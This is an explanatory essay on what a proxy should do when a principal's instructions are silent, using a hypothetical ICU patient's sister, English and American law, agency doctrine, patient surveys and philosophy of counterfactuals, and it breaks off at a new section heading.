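# What a proxy should do when its instructions are silent

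## When are a proxy's instructions silent?

A proxy makes decisions on behalf of another person, the principal. Examples include a daughter who consents to surgery for her unconscious father, an employee who buys stock for a shop owner, a lawyer who settles a claim for a client, and a software agent that books travel for its user. The principal usually gives the proxy some instructions, which include anything said or written to guide the proxy's decisions, whether in a contract, a letter, a clinic form or a casual remark. Instructions are silent on a decision when they do not settle it, and every proxy eventually faces such a decision because no set of instructions covers everything.

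In medicine, a proxy's instructions are usually silent. An advance directive is a document stating what care a person wants if they become unable to decide. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* (Chattopadhyay, Karel and Wendler, 2026) cites figures showing that about 36% of American patients outside prison have one, compared with fewer than 1% of prisoners. It also cites a study in which nearly half of hospital patients aged 60 or over needed someone else to decide for them. So most medical proxies start with nothing in writing, and the rest start with a document whose author could not know which illness they would face.

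Anna, our example throughout, is unconscious in intensive care after a severe infection. Some years ago she signed an advance directive refusing long-term ventilation, in which a machine would breathe for her. She wrote nothing about dialysis. Now her kidneys have failed, and she will die unless a dialysis machine filters her blood. The directive also named her sister as her proxy, and the doctors are waiting for her sister's decision.

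Whether Anna's written instructions are silent is a separate question from what her sister knows. The epistemic gap is what a proxy does not know about the principal's wishes and would need to know to decide as the principal would. The term narrows an idea from Crutchfield and Scheall's *Epistemic Burdens and the Incentives of Surrogate Decision-makers*, which uses "epistemic burden" for everything a surrogate must still learn before she can deliberately make the decision the patient would want. She may be ignorant of the patient's values, of what those values imply in the present situation, or of the medical facts. A doctor can supply the medical facts, so the epistemic gap includes only the first two. Anna's sister may know that Anna prizes her independence but not whether Anna would consider several dialysis sessions a week an intolerable loss of it.

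Crutchfield and Scheall also argue that, other things equal, surrogates tend to favour the options they know most about, regardless of what the patient would have chosen. They don't measure how strong this tendency is. But if they are even roughly right, a proxy who doesn't notice a gap in her instructions will tend to fill it with what is familiar to her.

Silence and gap can come apart. If Anna told her sister last month that she would accept dialysis, the directive is silent and there is no gap. The reverse happened in an English case that Mr Justice Poole (2025) decided in the Court of Protection, the court for people who lack the capacity to decide for themselves. In *Re AB*, a man of 43 suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest in May 2024. About a month earlier he had apparently signed a living will refusing life-prolonging treatment in just such a condition, and for nearly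 four months nobody showed it to his doctors. The instruction existed, and the people who needed it knew nothing of it. (AB's family dispute that the document is genuine. Poole had not yet settled that point when he ruled on what the document meant, so his reading assumes that it is.)

### Five kinds of silence

Under section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs such documents in England and Wales, an advance refusal does not apply if the treatment is not the one the person specified, if circumstances the person specified are absent, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected the decision. Anna's case falls under the first condition. She refused ventilation and the doctors propose dialysis, so her instruction is neither a refusal of dialysis nor consent to it.

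An ambiguous instruction is a different problem from a missing one. If Anna had needed a ventilator for twelve days, her sister would have had to decide whether twelve days is "long-term". AB wrote his document without a lawyer, and it contained several ambiguities of this kind. In one passage he refused treatment after a "bad brain injury" that left him with "no quality of life"; in another he refused it if he was unlikely to recover to a life without full-time care. An expert witness wondered what "no quality of life" meant. Poole read the document as a whole and used the second passage as the test, so doctors only had to ask whether AB would always need full-time care. Closer reading can sometimes resolve an ambiguity in this way, but it can't supply an instruction about dialysis, which Anna's directive doesn't mention.

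In other cases the words are clear and cover the matter, but circumstances have changed since the principal chose them. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of new medications that make a treatment much less burdensome. Such a change matters only if it would have altered the principal's decision. Poole thought AB might not have foreseen being kept alive for more than a year before anyone ruled on his refusal, but he was certain that the delay would only have strengthened AB's decision, so the refusal stood.

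The principal can change as well as the world. The same Notes give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions in writing, later converts to Islam and marries a Muslim man, and forgets to destroy the document. English law treats this separately, as a question of validity, because her conduct is clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining her fixed decision. For a proxy the practical result is much the same, because the written instruction no longer answers the question.

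A principal may also hand the open matters to the proxy. Anna might have written that her sister should decide everything except ventilation. Such words don't necessarily give her sister a free choice. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology* on refusing and stopping dialysis covers a similar situation, in which a patient appoints a representative through a durable power of attorney. It notes that patients may use this power where they have expressed no wishes or where unforeseen circumstances leave "gaps". The representative must still decide by the patient's presumed will.

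Finally, the principal may have left the matter open on purpose. AB's refusal referred to his being unlikely to regain the ability to make these decisions himself, but it was unclear whether he meant this as one more alternative trigger or as a condition on all the others. Poole took it as a condition on all of them, reasoning that AB cared so much about control that he would want to choose for himself if he was likely to recover the ability. A proxy who extended the refusal to a temporary incapacity would therefore have overridden AB's choice while seeming to fill a gap. Anna may also have left dialysis out deliberately, perhaps because her doctor raised it while she was drafting and she preferred not to commit herself. A deliberate omission and an oversight look identical on the page, so her sister would need evidence from outside the document, such as the doctor's memory of the conversation,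 to tell which it was.

### Disagreement with a clear instruction

Suppose Anna's lungs fail too, and the doctors propose to keep her on a ventilator for months. Her sister thinks the refusal was a mistake. She may be right, but Anna already answered this question, so there is no gap in the instructions for her sister to fill. In English law, a valid and applicable refusal has the same effect as one the patient makes now with full capacity. Poole stressed that neither the family's wishes nor the clinicians' opinion of the patient's wisdom can override it. Nobody needs to discuss what would be best for the patient.

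Keeping disagreement separate from silence takes some discipline, because almost any disagreement can be mistaken for one of the five kinds of silence. "She can't have meant this" sounds like a point about ambiguity, and "she never imagined this" like a point about changed circumstances. Sometimes they are, but each is a factual claim and needs evidence. The hospital trust that treated AB maintained for months that he had emerged from his disorder of consciousness, which would have meant that his refusal did not yet apply. The expert witness reviewed the records and found that they did not support this claim. On the related question of whether a patient has since acted against his own refusal, Poole warned that a court "should not strain" to find an inconsistency. A proxy can similarly ask herself whether she would be looking for a gap if the instruction had said what she hoped.

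### "Buy no more horses"

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others in business, has dealt with incomplete instructions for much longer than medicine has. Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells his agent, "Buy no more horses."

Someone then offers the agent a pony. A zoologist would call it a horse, but a child choosing a ride may not. Whether the owner's instruction covers the pony depends on why he gave it. If his stables are full or hay costs too much, he doesn't want a pony either. If he gave it because visitors walk past the big horses, he might be glad to have a pony for the children.

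Next, one of the horses dies. "No more" can mean no further purchases or no larger herd. The owner would probably accept a replacement if the stables had been full, since a stall is now free, but not if the owner has run short of money or plans to give up horses.

Then a dealer offers a fine horse at half its value. The owner's instructions clearly cover the purchase, so this is usually a case of disagreement rather than silence. An agent who buys because the price is so low has put his own judgement in place of the owner's, unless he has good grounds to believe that high prices were the owner's only reason for the instruction.

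Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of the American rules. In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), she argues that an agent must read instructions faithfully, in light of the principal's present wishes, and so may not exploit gaps in them. For example, an agent who buys ponies from his cousin cannot defend the purchase by saying that the instructions didn't mention ponies. DeMott bases the duty on what an agent is, a point she developed at length in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014). An agent is an extension of the principal, unlike some other fiduciaries (people with a legal duty of loyalty to another), who stand in for a beneficiary and pursue that person's best interests. Because the principal keeps the power to control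 the agent and give new instructions, the relevant wishes are those the principal has when the agent acts. If the owner gave the order in March because his stables were full, and builds new ones in June, the agent should at least doubt that the order still stands. The duty has a limit, because an agent may also hold contractual rights of his own, separate from his fiduciary duties.

Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, partly prevents agents from using "present wishes" as a licence to rewrite orders they find inconvenient. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, he may act on that meaning, even if it differs from the dictionary's. If he doesn't know, he must read them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the circumstances he has notice of and his duty of loyalty. An agent who has often heard the owner call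 ponies "horses" may therefore take "horses" to include the pony.

Anna's sister can use only part of this. The menagerie owner can answer the telephone and, if the agent guesses wrong, correct him before the next purchase, but Anna can do neither. For her, "present wishes" has to mean the wishes she would have if she could form and express them, which are harder to know.

### Authority and preference

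When his instructions are silent, the horse-buyer needs to know whether he has the authority to act at all and what the principal would want. The first part of section 2.02 gives the main rule on authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and to do acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when he decides how to act. Open Casebook, a teaching text, gives the example of a driver who takes a package across the country. He may buy petrol on the principal's account even though the principal never mentioned it, but he may not buy a gaming system.

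An agent's knowledge can also narrow her authority. For example, a photographer lets his business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and she understands from what he has told her that she may do nothing else to bind him. One cheque has a printed line on the back under which endorsement releases all claims against the publisher. Although her job is to endorse cheques, she understands that it doesn't include giving up the photographer's claims, so under the rule about known meanings the release falls outside her actual authority.

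In agency law, whether an agent has authority to act is closely related to whether the principal wants the act done. Under section 2.01, quoted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent acts with actual authority when he reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to act that way. An agent can therefore have authority to do something the principal did not want, if his belief was reasonable but mistaken. If he merely guessed, he lacks authority even when the guess was right.

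A proxy can have the authority to accept terms that the person it acts for does not want. *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2018) describes a case in which homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms of sale on the packaging, including a clause sending disputes to arbitration, and the roofers opened the packages. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that accepting those terms was incidental to buying and installing the shingles, so the clause bound the homeowners even though they were fighting it in court.

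In medicine, whether a proxy has authority and what the patient would want are more separate questions, because a proxy's authority usually comes from an appointment or a statute and does not depend on what she believes about the patient. By 2022, 44 American states had laws on surrogate decisions, most of which give the role to the person the patient designated or to the next of kin. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe how authority and knowledge can be mismatched in prisons. A surrogate whom a court appoints for a prisoner without family has authority but is unlikely to know the patient's wishes. A fellow prisoner who has grown close to the patient may know them better than anyone, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons does not let prisoners act as surrogates for one another. Anna's sister has clear authority because Anna named her, so only the question of what Anna would want remains open.

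### The usual order in medicine

For that question medical ethics has a standard procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out as the orthodox view and which Chattopadhyay and colleagues still call "widely accepted" in 2026:

1. Follow the patient's own instructions, if there are any.
2. Otherwise use substituted judgment: make the decision the patient would have made in these circumstances, judging by past decisions and values.
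3. If that is impossible, because the patient never had the capacity to decide or because too little is known, use best interests: choose what is best for the patient.

The order reflects the view that respect for autonomy ranks above beneficence. The argument is that if doctors must defer to a conscious patient's choice even when they think it unwise, they should not be free to do what they think best once she loses consciousness. They should follow the choice she made in advance or, if she made none, try to work out what she would have chosen. They should turn to her best interests, which are open to dispute, only when they have no evidence of what she would have chosen.

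When a directive is silent, the proxy moves from following it to substituted judgment, and if she cannot work out what the patient would have chosen, she moves to the patient's best interests. She must go through these steps for each decision, because a directive can settle one decision and leave another open. Anna's directive refuses ventilation but leaves dialysis open, a case overlooked when the order is stated, as it usually is, as if a patient either has a directive or lacks one. The directive still matters when Anna's sister turns to substituted judgment about dialysis. On the orthodox view, a directive is itself an aid to substituted judgment, so the refusal of ventilation is evidence of what Anna cares about.

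Not every legal system separates the three steps. In England, if there is no valid and applicable refusal, the court decides what is in the patient's best interests and treats the patient's known wishes as evidence of what those interests are. For example, AB's instructions about visits from his family were not binding, but Poole noted that a decision-maker would take them into account if they were genuine. This approach may differ less from the American order than it seems to, since a good account of what is best for Anna will give great weight to what she values.

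Some critics of the second step doubt that there is any fact about what an unconscious person would have chosen. Others point to dementia, where a patient who once wrote that she would not want to live in such a state may now clearly enjoy her garden and music, so her earlier and present interests conflict. Anna's sister does not face that conflict, because Anna is unconscious and has no new interests. Courts first developed substituted judgment for patients in Anna's position. Her sister needs a way to infer an answer about dialysis from Anna's refusal of ventilation and whatever else she knows about Anna.

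## Does silence leave the choice to the proxy's own judgement?

Anna's sister should try to infer Anna's answer only if Anna wanted her to. Anna may instead have left dialysis out of her instructions because she trusted her sister to decide.

A proxy can read silence in two ways. On the reconstruction reading, Anna's proxy must use substituted judgement, which means choosing as Anna would have chosen, and the proxy's own opinion of dialysis is irrelevant. On the trust reading, Anna wanted the proxy to use her own judgement, so the proxy may make a choice that Anna would not have made.

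Often both readings lead to the same decision. They lead to different decisions if, say, Anna's sister believes that Anna would have refused dialysis but thinks it worth trying. The best evidence would be Anna's own answer to whether her sister may accept a treatment that she thinks Anna would refuse. If Anna never answered that question, her sister has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the wording of the appointment. "My sister knows my views" suggests that she should decide as Anna would have, while "my sister will know what to do" suggests that she should use her own judgement.

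Another sign is the reason for the appointment. In *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* (1996), the philosopher Dan Brock retells the case of a man who named a cousin as his proxy instead of his wife of 35 years, because the cousin was a lawyer and he thought her training made her the best qualified. People probably want a proxy to use whatever they chose her for, whether that is her skill or how well she knows them.

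We can infer little from an omission, since the patient may simply not have known what to write. In the trial reported in *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease*, many patients could say broadly that they wanted to continue dialysis, or that they would not want to live in a vegetative state, but could not say what they would want in specific hypothetical circumstances. Eight patients said they were content to let their family and the medical staff decide, but in the patients' best interests, which limits the permission they gave.

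### How much leeway patients want to give

Many patients would not put their own instructions first, though that is the orthodox order in medicine. *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000) used data from five American teaching hospitals on patients who had said whether they wanted resuscitation. They had also said whether, if they lost the capacity to decide, their stated preference should prevail or their family and physician should make the decision. Of 513 older patients, 363 (70.8%) preferred to leave it to family and physician, as did 504 (78.0%) of 646 seriously ill patients.

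The patients may have been thinking of their families more than their doctors. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91% of patients wanted to include relatives in future discussions of their care, but only 36% wanted to include physicians.

For *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) recruited 503 people aged 50 or over in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and described four studies of Alzheimer's disease, ranging from a drug trial to an early test of gene transfer into the brain. Participants said whether they would want to take part if they could no longer decide for themselves, and then how much leeway they would give a close relative to do the opposite. Depending on the study, 57% to 71% gave some or complete leeway. Most of them chose "some", which the survey did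 not define, and at most 16% of all participants chose "complete".

People probably don't give leeway just because they haven't thought about what it involves. To check this, the researchers assigned some participants to a day of expert talks and group discussion about dementia research and its ethics. Compared with a control group, these participants became more willing to give leeway in three of the four scenarios, although the difference for the vaccine trial had faded a month later and the difference for gene transfer appeared only then. Self-selection remains a worry, since only 29% of the eligible people the researchers contacted agreed to take part.

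Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most people would also let a proxy override a stated preference to at least some degree. One is a 1992 survey by Sehgal and colleagues, which asked dialysis patients how strictly they wanted their directives followed.

These surveys all cover cases where the patient has stated a preference and the proxy might go against it, rather than cases where the patient has said nothing. Someone who would let her sister overrule her stated preference would presumably also let her sister decide where she had stated none. But someone who refuses that leeway may object only to having her stated preference overruled. The surveys therefore probably understate how many people would let a proxy decide a matter on which they had said nothing.

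But permission to depart from what the principal said does not necessarily include permission to depart from what she would want now. Participants in the 2013 survey said they gave leeway mainly because the relative would have newer or better information. Suppose a father once refused to join a vaccine trial, the vaccine has since become much safer, and his daughter enrols him. She has gone against his words but may have done what he would have done. She is reconstructing his decision with up-to-date facts, without giving any weight to her own values. Puchalski and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way, because they asked who should decide but not how.

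The difference matters because people choose differently for others than for themselves. In all four scenarios, participants were more willing to volunteer themselves than to enrol a loved one. The gap was only 0.17 to 0.27 points on a four-point scale, but it suggests that a proxy who follows her own judgement will be somewhat more protective than the principal would have been.

Proxies often favour reconstructing what the person would want. One of the older adults interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* said, "you do what you think they would want." Preferences also differ between countries. According to *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review of earlier studies, most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to delegate medical decisions to their families, while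 Western patients leaned more towards deciding alone or jointly. Anna's sister can start from the survey figures, but she should give more weight to what she knows about Anna.

### Contract and covenant

Principals can differ widely in how much they leave to a proxy's judgement. *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning* describes two care home residents, both aged 88. Tim says his sons are in charge and know all the rules he won't deviate from, while Ellen wants her family and friends to "balance my wishes with their own".

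Joseph Fins, a physician and ethicist at Cornell's medical college, describes this as the difference between a contract, under which the proxy carries out explicit instructions, and a covenant, under which she may interpret them in light of what has happened since. Relias Media's *Reciprocal responsibilities of patients and proxies* reports a 2005 study in which Fins and colleagues put scenarios to 50 pairs of patients and proxies, and to 52 former proxies for people who had died. Respondents' preference between the two models shifted with the course of the disease, the clarity of the prognosis and the quality of the instructions. When the prognosis was grim, they wanted the proxy to use judgement, even if the patient had originally asked for aggressive treatment.

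Patients and proxies were much stricter about refusals. If a patient had asked to be left alone, both groups wanted the proxy to obey. Fins calls this a valence effect and sums it up as "no means no". The patients also held more definite views than the proxies, leaning further towards contract or covenant. So Anna's sister can't assume that Anna was as relaxed about leeway as she is.

Evidence from other studies on refusals is mixed. In the 2013 survey, 74% to 81% of those willing to join a study would let a relative keep them out of it, but only 36% to 43% of those unwilling to join would let a relative enrol them. This fits the valence effect. But Puchalski and colleagues found that patients who did not want resuscitation were more likely than others to leave the decision to family and physician. Perhaps those patients expected their families and doctors to agree with them. Fins's study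 had only 50 pairs, so it would be rash to treat "no means no" as a general rule about what patients want.

Anna clearly refused ventilation, so her sister should treat that refusal as a contract. Anna left no instruction about dialysis to enforce, so her sister's role there is closer to a covenant, though the refusal of ventilation is still evidence of what Anna wants.

### "As you see fit"

A principal can explicitly give a proxy discretion and still expect the proxy to consider the principal's known preferences. DeMott imagines a menagerie owner who allows his agent to spend $100,000 on animals "as you see fit". The agent is then shown some cobras. If the agent knows that the owner can't stand snakes, he should not buy them, even though cobras are animals and the price is within the budget.

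The same would hold if Anna had written that her sister should decide about every other treatment as she saw fit. That instruction alone would not allow her sister to treat dialysis as an open question if she knew that Anna dreaded depending on any machine.

DeMott also considers a harder case than known aversions, in which an agent can sell to either of two buyers, T and Z, and knows that the principal slightly prefers T. She thinks the agent should respect even a slight preference and sell to T. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt disagrees and thinks discretion leaves the agent free to choose Z.

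Whether the agent may choose Z depends largely on his reason. If Z is more likely to pay on time, the principal would probably want the agent to consider that, and it may outweigh a slight preference for T. DeMott can accept this, since the agent is still serving the principal's wishes. If the agent merely finds Z better company, that doesn't matter to the principal, and it is hard to see why the agent should disregard the principal's preference for T. Greenawalt's view is more attractive where a principal grants discretion to save everyone trouble. An owner who says "sell to whichever you like, I don't want to think about it" may not want his agent to worry about slight preferences. But the agent needs evidence that the owner meant this, and "as you see fit" alone is weak evidence.

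### Where a proxy's authority comes from

If Anna's sister refuses dialysis for Anna, and a doctor who has known Anna for years thinks the sister has misjudged her, why should the sister's decision prevail?

Brock gives six grounds for the authority of family members, several of which may apply at once. A democratic legal process may have given the relative the role. The patient may have chosen her. She will usually know the patient best and care most about her. The decision will affect her more than anyone except the patient. Justice limits how much a family must sacrifice for one member. Finally, families make decisions together and shape who their members are. Brock gives no fixed ranking of these grounds because their strength varies from family to family.

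What a proxy may consider also depends on the grounds for her authority. If Anna survives, her sister may have to drive her to dialysis several times a week. If the sister's authority rests on Anna's choice or on her knowledge of Anna, this burden counts only as much as Anna would have counted it. If it rests on how the decision affects the sister, the burden counts in its own right. Brock questions this second view because a conscious patient is allowed to ignore the effects of her choice on her family, and it is unclear why those effects should gain weight once she loses consciousness.

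A proxy's authority is more secure when it rests on the patient's choice than when it rests on knowledge of the patient, because relatives often predict badly and someone else may know better. Brock argues that a formal appointment, like a will, transfers authority that Anna already had, as well as providing evidence of whom she wanted. It gives her sister a right to decide, which others have a duty to respect. That right protects even some poor decisions, though fewer than Anna could have made for herself. Brock still expects the appointed proxy to act in good faith, which often means working out how the patient's wishes and values apply to circumstances she did not foresee. The sister should therefore normally try to make the choice Anna would have made.

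In *Moral authority and proxy decision-making*, Wrigley doubts that one person can transfer this authority to another. Wrigley contrasts a proxy with an accountant, whose decisions the client can approve or reject. Anna cannot reject her sister's decisions, so her sister has authority over her. Wrigley then sets out a dilemma. If the sister's decisions carry the full authority of Anna's own, she must also be able to appoint a proxy. Before an operation of her own, she could appoint her husband to decide for both women, he could later appoint his brother, and Anna's life might depend on a man she had never met. But if the sister cannot appoint a proxy, she has less authority than Anna had, and others have a weaker duty to obey her. Wrigley concludes that proxies are better understood as advisers. Doctors should take their word as a good indication of what the patient wants, but may overrule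 it.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives a reason to doubt the dilemma's assumption that a limited authority must also be a weak one. He describes authorisation as the transfer of a power with boundaries. A proxy's act counts as the principal's own if and only if it falls within those boundaries. An owner can authorise an estate agent to sell his house but not to appoint a replacement, and this doesn't make the sale any less valid. Anna could likewise give her sister full authority over her treatment but no authority to choose the next proxy. Wrigley considers a similar division and replies that such a proxy would not have all the authority Anna had. That is true, but it doesn't follow that her sister's decision about dialysis carries less weight.

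The comparison with the accountant is harder to answer. Anna can't dismiss her sister the way the owner of the house can dismiss his estate agent, so the people around Anna have more reason to check that her sister is staying within her authority.

Howard's *Annotated Dissertation Chapter Outline* gives the proxy's own views a different role. It treats acting on someone's behalf as a joint venture for which both people may have to answer. On this view, the proxy should imagine the two of them negotiating in good faith, each able to influence the other, and do what they would have agreed. She should not simply do what is best for the principal, as a benefactor would, or what the principal would want. For example, Anna might have refused dialysis at first, then agreed to a month's trial after her sister offered to sit with her through every session. A proxy who considered only Anna's first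 reaction would miss that option.

The danger is that the sister speaks for both sides and can win every imagined argument. Howard's requirement that a proxy be trustworthy offers some protection. A proxy must act on the reasons she takes the principal to have, and must be able to explain her decision in terms the principal should be able to accept. She can't rely on "She'll thank me later", because approval that the treatment itself brings about can't justify the treatment. These conditions would stop a sister who knows she is pleasing herself, but they are less help if she sincerely imagines Anna as more persuadable than she was.

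### Does being chosen count for more than being right?

Suppose a colleague of Anna's has predicted her decisions for years, more accurately than her sister has, but Anna, who knew them both, named her sister as proxy. Fins and colleagues distinguish two sources of a proxy's moral authority: her knowledge of the patient's wishes and the fact that the patient chose her. The colleague has the knowledge, but Anna didn't choose him, so his greater accuracy is not enough to justify replacing her sister.

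His knowledge still counts. If he reports that Anna told him last year she would never accept dialysis, her sister's appointment doesn't make his report less likely to be true. The sister keeps the right to decide, but she can't discount his report just because Anna chose her.

The sister's own judgement matters most when the evidence leaves the question open. Suppose she has listened to everyone and thinks Anna would have been as likely to accept dialysis as to refuse it. Two conscientious proxies could then decide differently without either wronging Anna. Somebody has to choose, and Anna picked her sister to do it. Unless Anna or the law has set some other default, that gives the sister's judgement weight regardless of how accurate it is.

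If instead the sister is fairly sure that Anna would have refused, her appointment alone doesn't entitle her to accept. She would need evidence that Anna gave her the leeway to accept anyway. Many people would give a proxy that leeway, but between about a fifth and two fifths of the people in the American surveys would not let a proxy override their stated preferences, and Anna may have felt the same way. Kim and colleagues recommend asking people about leeway when asking about their preferences. If the form Anna signed had included that question, her sister would know how much leeway Anna wanted her to have.

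## Is there a fact about what the principal would have chosen?

Anna's sister doesn't know whether Anna would have accepted dialysis. Anna may have had a view that her sister never heard. Or Anna may never have thought about dialysis, in which case there may be no view to discover.

Unformed preferences are common, even among the kidney patients in the planning trial described earlier, who had more reason than Anna to think about their future care. Many of us find it hard to know what we would choose for ourselves, as Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) observe in their editorial *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*.

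A preference that Anna never formed may still be predictable. If she had hated every kind of dependence for thirty years, she would probably have refused dialysis once someone explained it to her, because refusing follows from what she already cared about. But suppose she valued her independence, also badly wanted to see her nephew grow up, and never had to weigh one against the other. Her answer might have depended on who explained dialysis to her and how well she had slept.

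More evidence helps the sister if Anna had a view, or had values that settle the matter. But if Anna's answer would have depended on how the conversation went, her sister could read every letter Anna ever wrote and still not find it. The sister can't easily tell which situation she is in. One sign that Anna had no settled preference is that people who knew her well remember her saying opposite things, and all of them seem to be right about the occasion they remember.

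### Which Anna?

*What the Patient Would Have Decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen 2007) argues that the usual formula for substituted judgment, "what the patient would have decided if competent", is incomplete. Taken literally, it requires Anna's sister to imagine Anna deciding about dialysis and work out what she would choose, knowing only that Anna is competent in that situation. But competence comes in degrees, and a competent person can be cheerful or gloomy, well or badly informed, alone or surrounded by family. If Anna would accept dialysis in some of these states and refuse it in others, the formula doesn't pick out either decision. Somebody has to fill in the missing conditions, and needs a reason for choosing those conditions over others.

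*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* discusses which version of Anna the sister should imagine. The sister could imagine Anna as she was when last competent. But Anna may have been feverish and frightened in an ambulance then, and people who lose their abilities slowly are often at their worst just before they lose them altogether. The sister could instead imagine Anna at her most capable, say at 35. But Anna's circumstances at 35 would also have influenced her answer, and it isn't obvious why they should govern her treatment now.

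The sister could ask how Anna characteristically made decisions, but this may not give her an answer. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen describe a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life. If asked about life support, he would characteristically have been apathetic, so he would probably have made no decision. The remaining option is to ask what an idealised Anna would choose if she knew all the facts and had thought them over calmly. This Anna never existed, and if the aim is to respect the real Anna's autonomy, it is unclear why her sister should follow the idealised Anna's choice.

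The choice among these candidates can determine whether a patient lives. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* describes Phil, a retired philosopher who devoted his life to his work and his family but became so anxious in old age that he avoided even minor decisions. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted the doctors to switch it off, but the older Phil would probably have found that decision too daunting, so it would have stayed on.

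The objection identifies a real problem with the formula, but a limited one, because some ways of filling in the conditions are plainly bad. If Anna always misunderstood percentages, her sister has no reason to repeat that mistake when deciding for her. Broström's doctoral thesis, *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), which includes the joint article, argues that the proxy should imagine somewhat favourable conditions, in which the patient has the relevant facts, has thought about them properly and is not under undue influence. These conditions are still idealised, but a mild idealisation can leave Anna's values alone and remove only errors that she would have wanted removed.

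The objection also makes no practical difference when every reasonable way of imagining the choice leads to the same answer. If Anna would have refused dialysis whether she was asked in the ambulance, at 35, or after a week of talks with a kidney specialist, it doesn't matter which of these situations her sister imagines.

### Accepting in the nearest world

"If Anna could decide, she would accept" is a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would happen if things were different. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis explained such claims using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The claim about Anna is true if she accepts dialysis in the nearest worlds, the ones that differ from ours only as much as they must for her to be able to decide.

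A conditional about what the principal would have chosen must be stated carefully. Nagasawa's *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* discusses Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who fell into a coma during a hernia operation in 1979. Fox had said that doctors may withdraw a respirator only if the patient is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. The philosopher Edward Wierenga pointed out that if Fox had been able to consent, he would have been neither deeply unconscious nor beyond hope, so he would not have consented. In the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, the court had tried to avoid this kind of problem by imagining the patient "miraculously lucid for an interval" before she sank back into the same condition. Wierenga answered that if Fox had just woken by a miracle, he might have begged his doctors to wait for another one.

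Nagasawa repairs the conditional by separating the person who decides from the patient who gets the treatment. We ask what Fox, awake in the nearest world where he can decide, would want doctors to do for the unconscious Fox in ours. Likewise, an Anna who is awake with healthy kidneys can decide what should happen to the Anna who is unconscious with failed kidneys.

This repair doesn't help when several worlds are equally near. Suppose that in one world a kidney specialist visits Anna in the morning and begins by describing patients who have gone back to work, and she accepts. In another he visits in the evening and begins by listing everything she will no longer be allowed to eat, and she refuses. Neither world is closer to ours, because in ours no specialist ever spoke to her.

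Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about this case. On Lewis's theory, "she would accept" is true only if Anna accepts in all the nearest worlds. She accepts in some and refuses in others, so "she would accept" and "she would refuse" are both false, and we can truly say only that she might accept and might refuse. Stalnaker thought that a conditional always concerns a single nearest world. Anna either accepts or refuses in that world, so "either she would accept or she would refuse" must be true. When two worlds tie, nothing settles which of them we are talking about, so neither half of that sentence is definitely true even though the whole is. Similarly, we might insist that a man with thinning hair is either bald or not, while admitting that nothing makes either description definitely correct.

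Whether Lewis or Stalnaker is right, showing that Anna would not clearly have accepted dialysis is not by itself evidence that she would have refused it. If she accepts in some of the nearest worlds and refuses in others, Lewis would say that "she would have accepted" and "she would have refused" are both false, and Stalnaker would say that neither is definitely true.

Nagasawa's own argument is about patients who were never competent. John Storar, who was 52 and had terminal bladder cancer, had a mental age of about 18 months. A trial judge found that he would have preferred to stop his blood transfusions if he had been able to decide. Nagasawa objects that we have no idea what the nearest world with a competent Storar is like, and no past decisions of his from which to infer what he would choose there. An appeal court made a similar point by comparing the question to whether, "if it snowed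 all summer", it would be winter. Anna made decisions for decades, so her sister can say a good deal about the nearby worlds, though she may find that Anna chooses differently in different ones.

Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision-Making*, thinks the problem reaches well beyond people like Storar, mainly because we often can't determine whether a counterfactual about a patient is true, and because we are under strong pressure to interpret such claims charitably and grant that they are. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the example of Caesar commanding in the Korean War. We can say he would have used the atom bomb if we hold his ruthlessness fixed, or catapults if we hold fixed his knowledge of weapons. Similarly, Anna's sister could say that Anna would have refused, holding fixed her love of independence, while their brother says that she would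 have accepted, holding fixed her devotion to her nephew. A listener who grants each of them their assumptions has no way to decide between them.

This is a serious worry about using such claims to check a proxy's decision. It is less serious if the proxy says what she is holding fixed, since others can then argue about whether those things mattered most to Anna.

Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, defend substituted judgment against the charge that it rests on flawed counterfactual reasoning. Their article appeared online in 2009, before Wrigley's, so it answers the general charge and not his version. They accept that appealing to possible worlds may avoid the alleged flaw, but they think the philosophers who have tried this haven't understood the moral point of substituted judgment well enough. They argue that once we understand it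 better, we may have to rethink how much accuracy and objectivity to demand of a proxy. This doesn't remove the ties between worlds, but if they are right, how much the ties matter depends on why we care what Anna would have chosen.

### Consent that nobody gave

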